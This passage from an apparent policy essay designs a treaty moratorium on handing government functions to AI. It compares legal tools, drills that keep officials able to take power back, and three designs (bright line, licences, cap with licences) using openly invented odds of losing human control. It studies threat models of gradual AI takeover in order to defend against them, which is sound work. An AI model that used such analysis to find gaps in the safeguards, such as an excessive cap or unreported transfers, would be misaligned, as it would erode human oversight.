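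American environmental rules from 1978 went further than the Irish ones. They required federal agencies to consider an action's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever took them and without proof of a common plan. But the requirement has proved easy to weaken. The government dropped it in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew the entire set of regulations in 2025. That year the Supreme Court also held that an agency reviewing a new railway in Utah did not have to study the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve.

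American tax law counts steps together for a different reason. Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court can treat several formally separate steps as one. If a woman gives small tax-free sums to five friends, on the understanding that they will pass the money to her son, the court can tax her for one large gift to him. Judges use three tests: whether the first step committed the taxpayer to the rest, whether she planned all of them from the start to reach one result, and whether any step would have been pointless alone.

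A ministry that secretly planned to automate the army in ten stages would fail the test about planning. But a country that drifted through the handover series would pass all three tests, because nobody had committed to the next transfer or planned the whole series, and each transfer was worthwhile on its own. The tax doctrine is therefore useful against salami slicing but almost useless against drift. A succession moratorium should add up the effects of the transfers, as the environmental rules did, and use evidence of a plan only to decide how severe the punishment should be.

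These laws assess the steps together, but don't by themselves stop them. An environmental assessment informs the authorities, who may still approve the project, and a tax court only increases the tax owed. A moratorium would have to refuse permission when the combined steps amount to something it prohibits.

### Devices that use both forms

A bright line and case-by-case judgement can work together, as they did in Ireland's rules on quarrying. These required an assessment for extracting stone, gravel, sand or clay from more than five hectares. The local authority could also require one for a smaller site if it thought significant effects were likely, so staying below the threshold didn't guarantee an exemption.

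Drafters can also set a fixed rule for when something stops and leave the restart to judgement. Nuclear reactors work roughly like this. If a measurement such as pressure passes a set level, the reactor shuts down automatically, and staff investigate before they restart it. A moratorium could suspend all further transfers in a country whenever officials failed a drill that required them to run some area for a week without AI. The commission would decide when transfers could resume. Keeping transfers suspended is easier than halting one after a ministry has spent the money, so the commission would need less courage than it would with a licence. But a ministry that feared a suspension would be tempted to make the drill easy, so the treaty would have to specify the drill as carefully as the line.

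The commission also needs a rule for cases it can't decide. Under American merger law, companies that have notified the authorities can generally go ahead if nobody objects within a waiting period, whereas a company with a new medicine must wait for the regulator to approve it. Requiring approval is better for transfers to AI, because otherwise a ministry could overwhelm the commission with applications and win by default. Refusing every unclear case will mean that people keep running some harmless services more slowly than AI would, but only until somebody produces better evidence.

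Expiry dates are meant to stop the commission from becoming permanent, but they can also end a restriction that people still need. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to last 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. So an expiry date does not guarantee that a rule will end or that anyone will reconsider it properly.

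A moratorium could set different expiry rules for its parts. The ban on irreversible transfers would have no expiry date, though the signatories could end it through a demanding procedure with a long delay. The commission's mandate would lapse every ten years unless parliaments renewed it, and if it lapsed, nobody could issue new licences. Governments that want more transfers would therefore have a reason to support renewal, and governments that distrust the commission could remove it by opposing renewal. Each licence would lapse after five years unless the ministry showed that it could still do the work itself. With 40 licences in force, the commission would review about eight a year.

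### Keeping people able to take power back

Licences that expire are useful only if someone is still able to resume the work. Some people who expect AI to take over important decisions think it may later return them, perhaps because the emergency that prompted the handover has passed. They argue that this is likely enough to justify keeping human decision-making institutions in place in the meantime. Even someone who welcomes a handover should find this argument appealing, because maintaining the institutions is a small burden compared with needing them and being unable to use them.

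Keeping the institutions on paper would not be enough. An official who only reviews an AI's budgets gets no practice in finding the options, ranking them, choosing under pressure and dealing with the consequences, and she became a competent reviewer by doing these things for years. Her reviews may still sound sensible long after she has lost the ability to produce a budget herself. If the AI performs well, nothing will expose this loss, and the finance ministry will question the expense of running two budget offices.

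A treaty could therefore require officials to run every transferred area from start to finish without AI for one month a year. If each transfer saves €1 billion a year, a month without AI gives up about €83 million, so drills in 40 areas would take about €3.3 billion from savings of €40 billion. The real cost would be higher, because the ministry must also keep and train the staff, and some services would be worse for a month, but it is still a modest price for evidence that the country can go back. A rule should fix the duty to hold the drills, because they will look most wasteful when things are going well, and an elected government will be under pressure to cut them. The commission should judge whether the officials coped.

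Being able to take power back has its own dangers. Adelstein and Moorhouse also discussed on Forethought's podcast whether a handover should be reversible or whether humanity should bind itself to it, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast to get past the Sirens. People might retake control in a panic, or a faction might make that decision for everyone. Someone who trusted the AI systems more than they trusted future voters could prefer an irreversible handover. But the whole purpose of a moratorium is to leave the choice about such a handover open, so making one during the moratorium would defeat that purpose.

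### Three designs in the handover series

To compare the designs, suppose we know, as the drafters don't, that five of the 100 areas, including the army and network security, would each end human control if AI took it over. The other 95 are harmless until AI holds more than 50 of them. The drafters have recognised four of the five dangerous areas but think the fifth, say the identity register, is routine. Each time a commission examines an application for a dangerous area, it has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, and a ministry that is refused applies again each year for ten years.

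With a line alone, the treaty bans AI from the four areas the drafters recognised and allows any 40 of the other 96, so the country never reaches 51 ordinary transfers. But if ministries choose the 40 without knowing which are dangerous, there is a 40 in 96 chance (about 42 per cent) that they include the identity register. The line also blocks about ten transfers that would have done no harm.

Under **a licence alone**, the commission considers all 100 areas on their merits. It examines the identity register more closely than the drafters did and will probably refuse it. However, it receives 50 applications for the five dangerous areas over ten years, and the chance that it wrongly approves at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Each ordinary transfer also looks as harmless as the last, so unless the commission adopts its own limit, it approves the 51st, and human control ends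 even if the commission has made no mistake about any dangerous area.

**A treaty can combine a cumulative cap with licences below it.** In this design, the treaty bans the same four areas, caps the total at 40 and requires a licence for each transfer within the cap. The commission can refuse a transfer within the cap but cannot approve one that would exceed it. The identity register now needs a licence, and the chance of at least one wrong approval over ten applications is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

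| Design | Chance of losing control through a dangerous area | Effect of ordinary transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Line alone | 42% | Stop at 40, so control survives |
| Licence alone | 39% | Continue past 50, so control ends |
| Cap with licences | At most 10% | Stop at 40, so control survives |

The figures are invented, and real mistakes would not be independent, but one result doesn't depend on the figures. If the commission became so corrupt that it approved everything, the third design would turn into the first, with the bans and the cap still in force. As long as the commission has no power over the line, it can't make the third design worse than a line alone, whereas under the licence alone a corrupt commission could approve anything.

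The cap would also help by making ministries compete for the 40 places, since each would then have a reason to point out the risks in the others' applications. A country that wanted AI in a new area could make room by taking back one it had already handed over. Doing this occasionally would give it better evidence that it could reverse a transfer than a drill that everyone knows is temporary. Inspectors would need to check that the ministry had actually taken the area back and hadn't just renamed the AI an adviser.

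The third design fails if the cap is too high. If 30 ordinary transfers were enough to end human control, a cap of 40 would not prevent it, even with an honest commission, unless failed drills revealed the danger in time. The design also fails if ministries transfer areas without applying, like the sheep farmers, and the annual inspection misses the transfers. It covers only the state, so it would do nothing about the loss of influence through jobs and news that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
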